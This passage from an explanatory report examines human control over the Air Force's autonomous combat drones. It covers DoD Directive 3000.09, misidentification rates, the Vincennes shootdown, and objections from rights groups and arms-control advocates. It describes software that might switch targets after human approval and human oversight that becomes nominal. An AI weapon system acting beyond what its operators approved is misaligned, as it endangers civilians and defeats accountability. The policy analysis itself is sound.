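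After a human operator orders an attack, the drone carries out the engagement autonomously "within the parameters established by that operator", according to Air Data News. The software might choose the drone's path and when to launch the missile. If a person approves an attack on an enemy jet 40 miles away and a friendly jet then crosses the enemy's path, the software could confuse the two tracks and send the missile to the wrong aircraft, even though the person chose the right one. The value of human approval therefore depends on how long it lasts, how precisely it identifies the target, and whether the person can withdraw it.

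Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the wider rules. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. By these definitions, a CCA used as the Air Force describes is semi-autonomous, even if its software flies the whole mission.

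The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve every shot, although many people believe it does, and it leaves room for weapons that choose their own targets. Most of those weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous systems and certain defensive weapons that operators supervise don't need them.

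The Air Force's rule for CCAs is therefore stricter than the Pentagon's, and the Air Force could relax it without a change in law. The directive wouldn't forbid an AIR agent from choosing its own targets, but it would require reviews and testing. The testing has to be realistic and include opponents who adapt, and substantial changes to the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon can require a new senior review. That could slow the frequent software updates the Air Force wants.

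The 2023 text still appears to be in force in December 2026. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that the definitions needed an update, so they were presumably still in force then, and the Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced a revision since. Tan complained that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CCAs illustrate the difficulty, because an operator who selects a formation and lets the software decide which target to shoot first is arguably still using a semi-autonomous weapon.

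### Objections and the military's replies

Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign want a treaty that requires meaningful human control over the use of force. Some of their arguments concern weapons that find and attack people on the ground, and have little to do with AIR. A fighter jet is a military target by its nature, and few civilians are at 30,000 feet. However, civilians at that altitude are in airliners, so a mistake could kill hundreds of people.

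Their worry about human control that is only nominal applies to CCAs. Suppose there are 10 enemy fighters and 90 other aircraft in an area, and software identifies each correctly 99% of the time. On average it will label 9.9 of the fighters and 0.9 of the others as enemies, so about one enemy label in 12 is wrong. A pilot who approves every attack the software proposes prevents none of these errors. To catch them, the pilot needs independent information and time to consider it, but beyond visual range most of the information comes through the same sensors and software.

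The military's usual reply is that people make such mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking its climb for a descent, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system had recorded the climb correctly. An AI agent wouldn't have been frightened, and it might have read the altitude properly. This is a good argument against treating human approval as sufficient, but it doesn't show that an agent would make fewer mistakes overall. The Air Force hasn't published figures on how often its software misidentifies aircraft.

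The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. An agent trained by reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate for such a ban if it selects targets, because even its developers can't read its tactics from its network. Officials can answer that they don't need to understand the network if simpler software limits where the drone may fly and when it may fire. Such software works well for enforcing a boundary on a map but less well for identifying targets, since no short rule can tell an enemy fighter from an airliner that has turned off its transponder.

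Military planners also argue that waiting for approval can lose a fight. If one pilot directs four drones and needs five seconds to consider each request, the last drone waits 20 seconds. In that time, two groups closing at 1,000 knots come 5.6 nautical miles nearer. A drone whose link is jammed can't request approval at all. Critics therefore doubt that human approval will last, and Frank Kendall's willingness to trust the X-62A's AI with launch decisions gives them some support. Long-range combat eases the problem a little, because a pilot can often spare five seconds before firing at a target 30 miles away, but almost never in a dogfight.

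Human Rights Watch has also warned of an accountability gap, in which an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully but no person intended or could have foreseen it. The Pentagon responds that the people who authorize, direct and operate a weapon remain responsible for using it lawfully. This seems adequate for a CCA attack that a named operator ordered, unless the software switched targets afterward. It would be much harder to apply if an AI agent had chosen the target, and investigators would need a detailed record of the information available to both the software and the operator.

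Arms-control advocates, including the Arms Control Association, fear that opposing automated systems could escalate a clash before anyone can intervene. Two drones that meet over disputed water might each classify the other's defensive turn as the start of an attack. But restraint can be easier when the aircraft lost has no crew. After Iran shot down an uncrewed US surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of a drone. That restraint depended on having time to reconsider, which a government wouldn't have if its own drones had already fired back.
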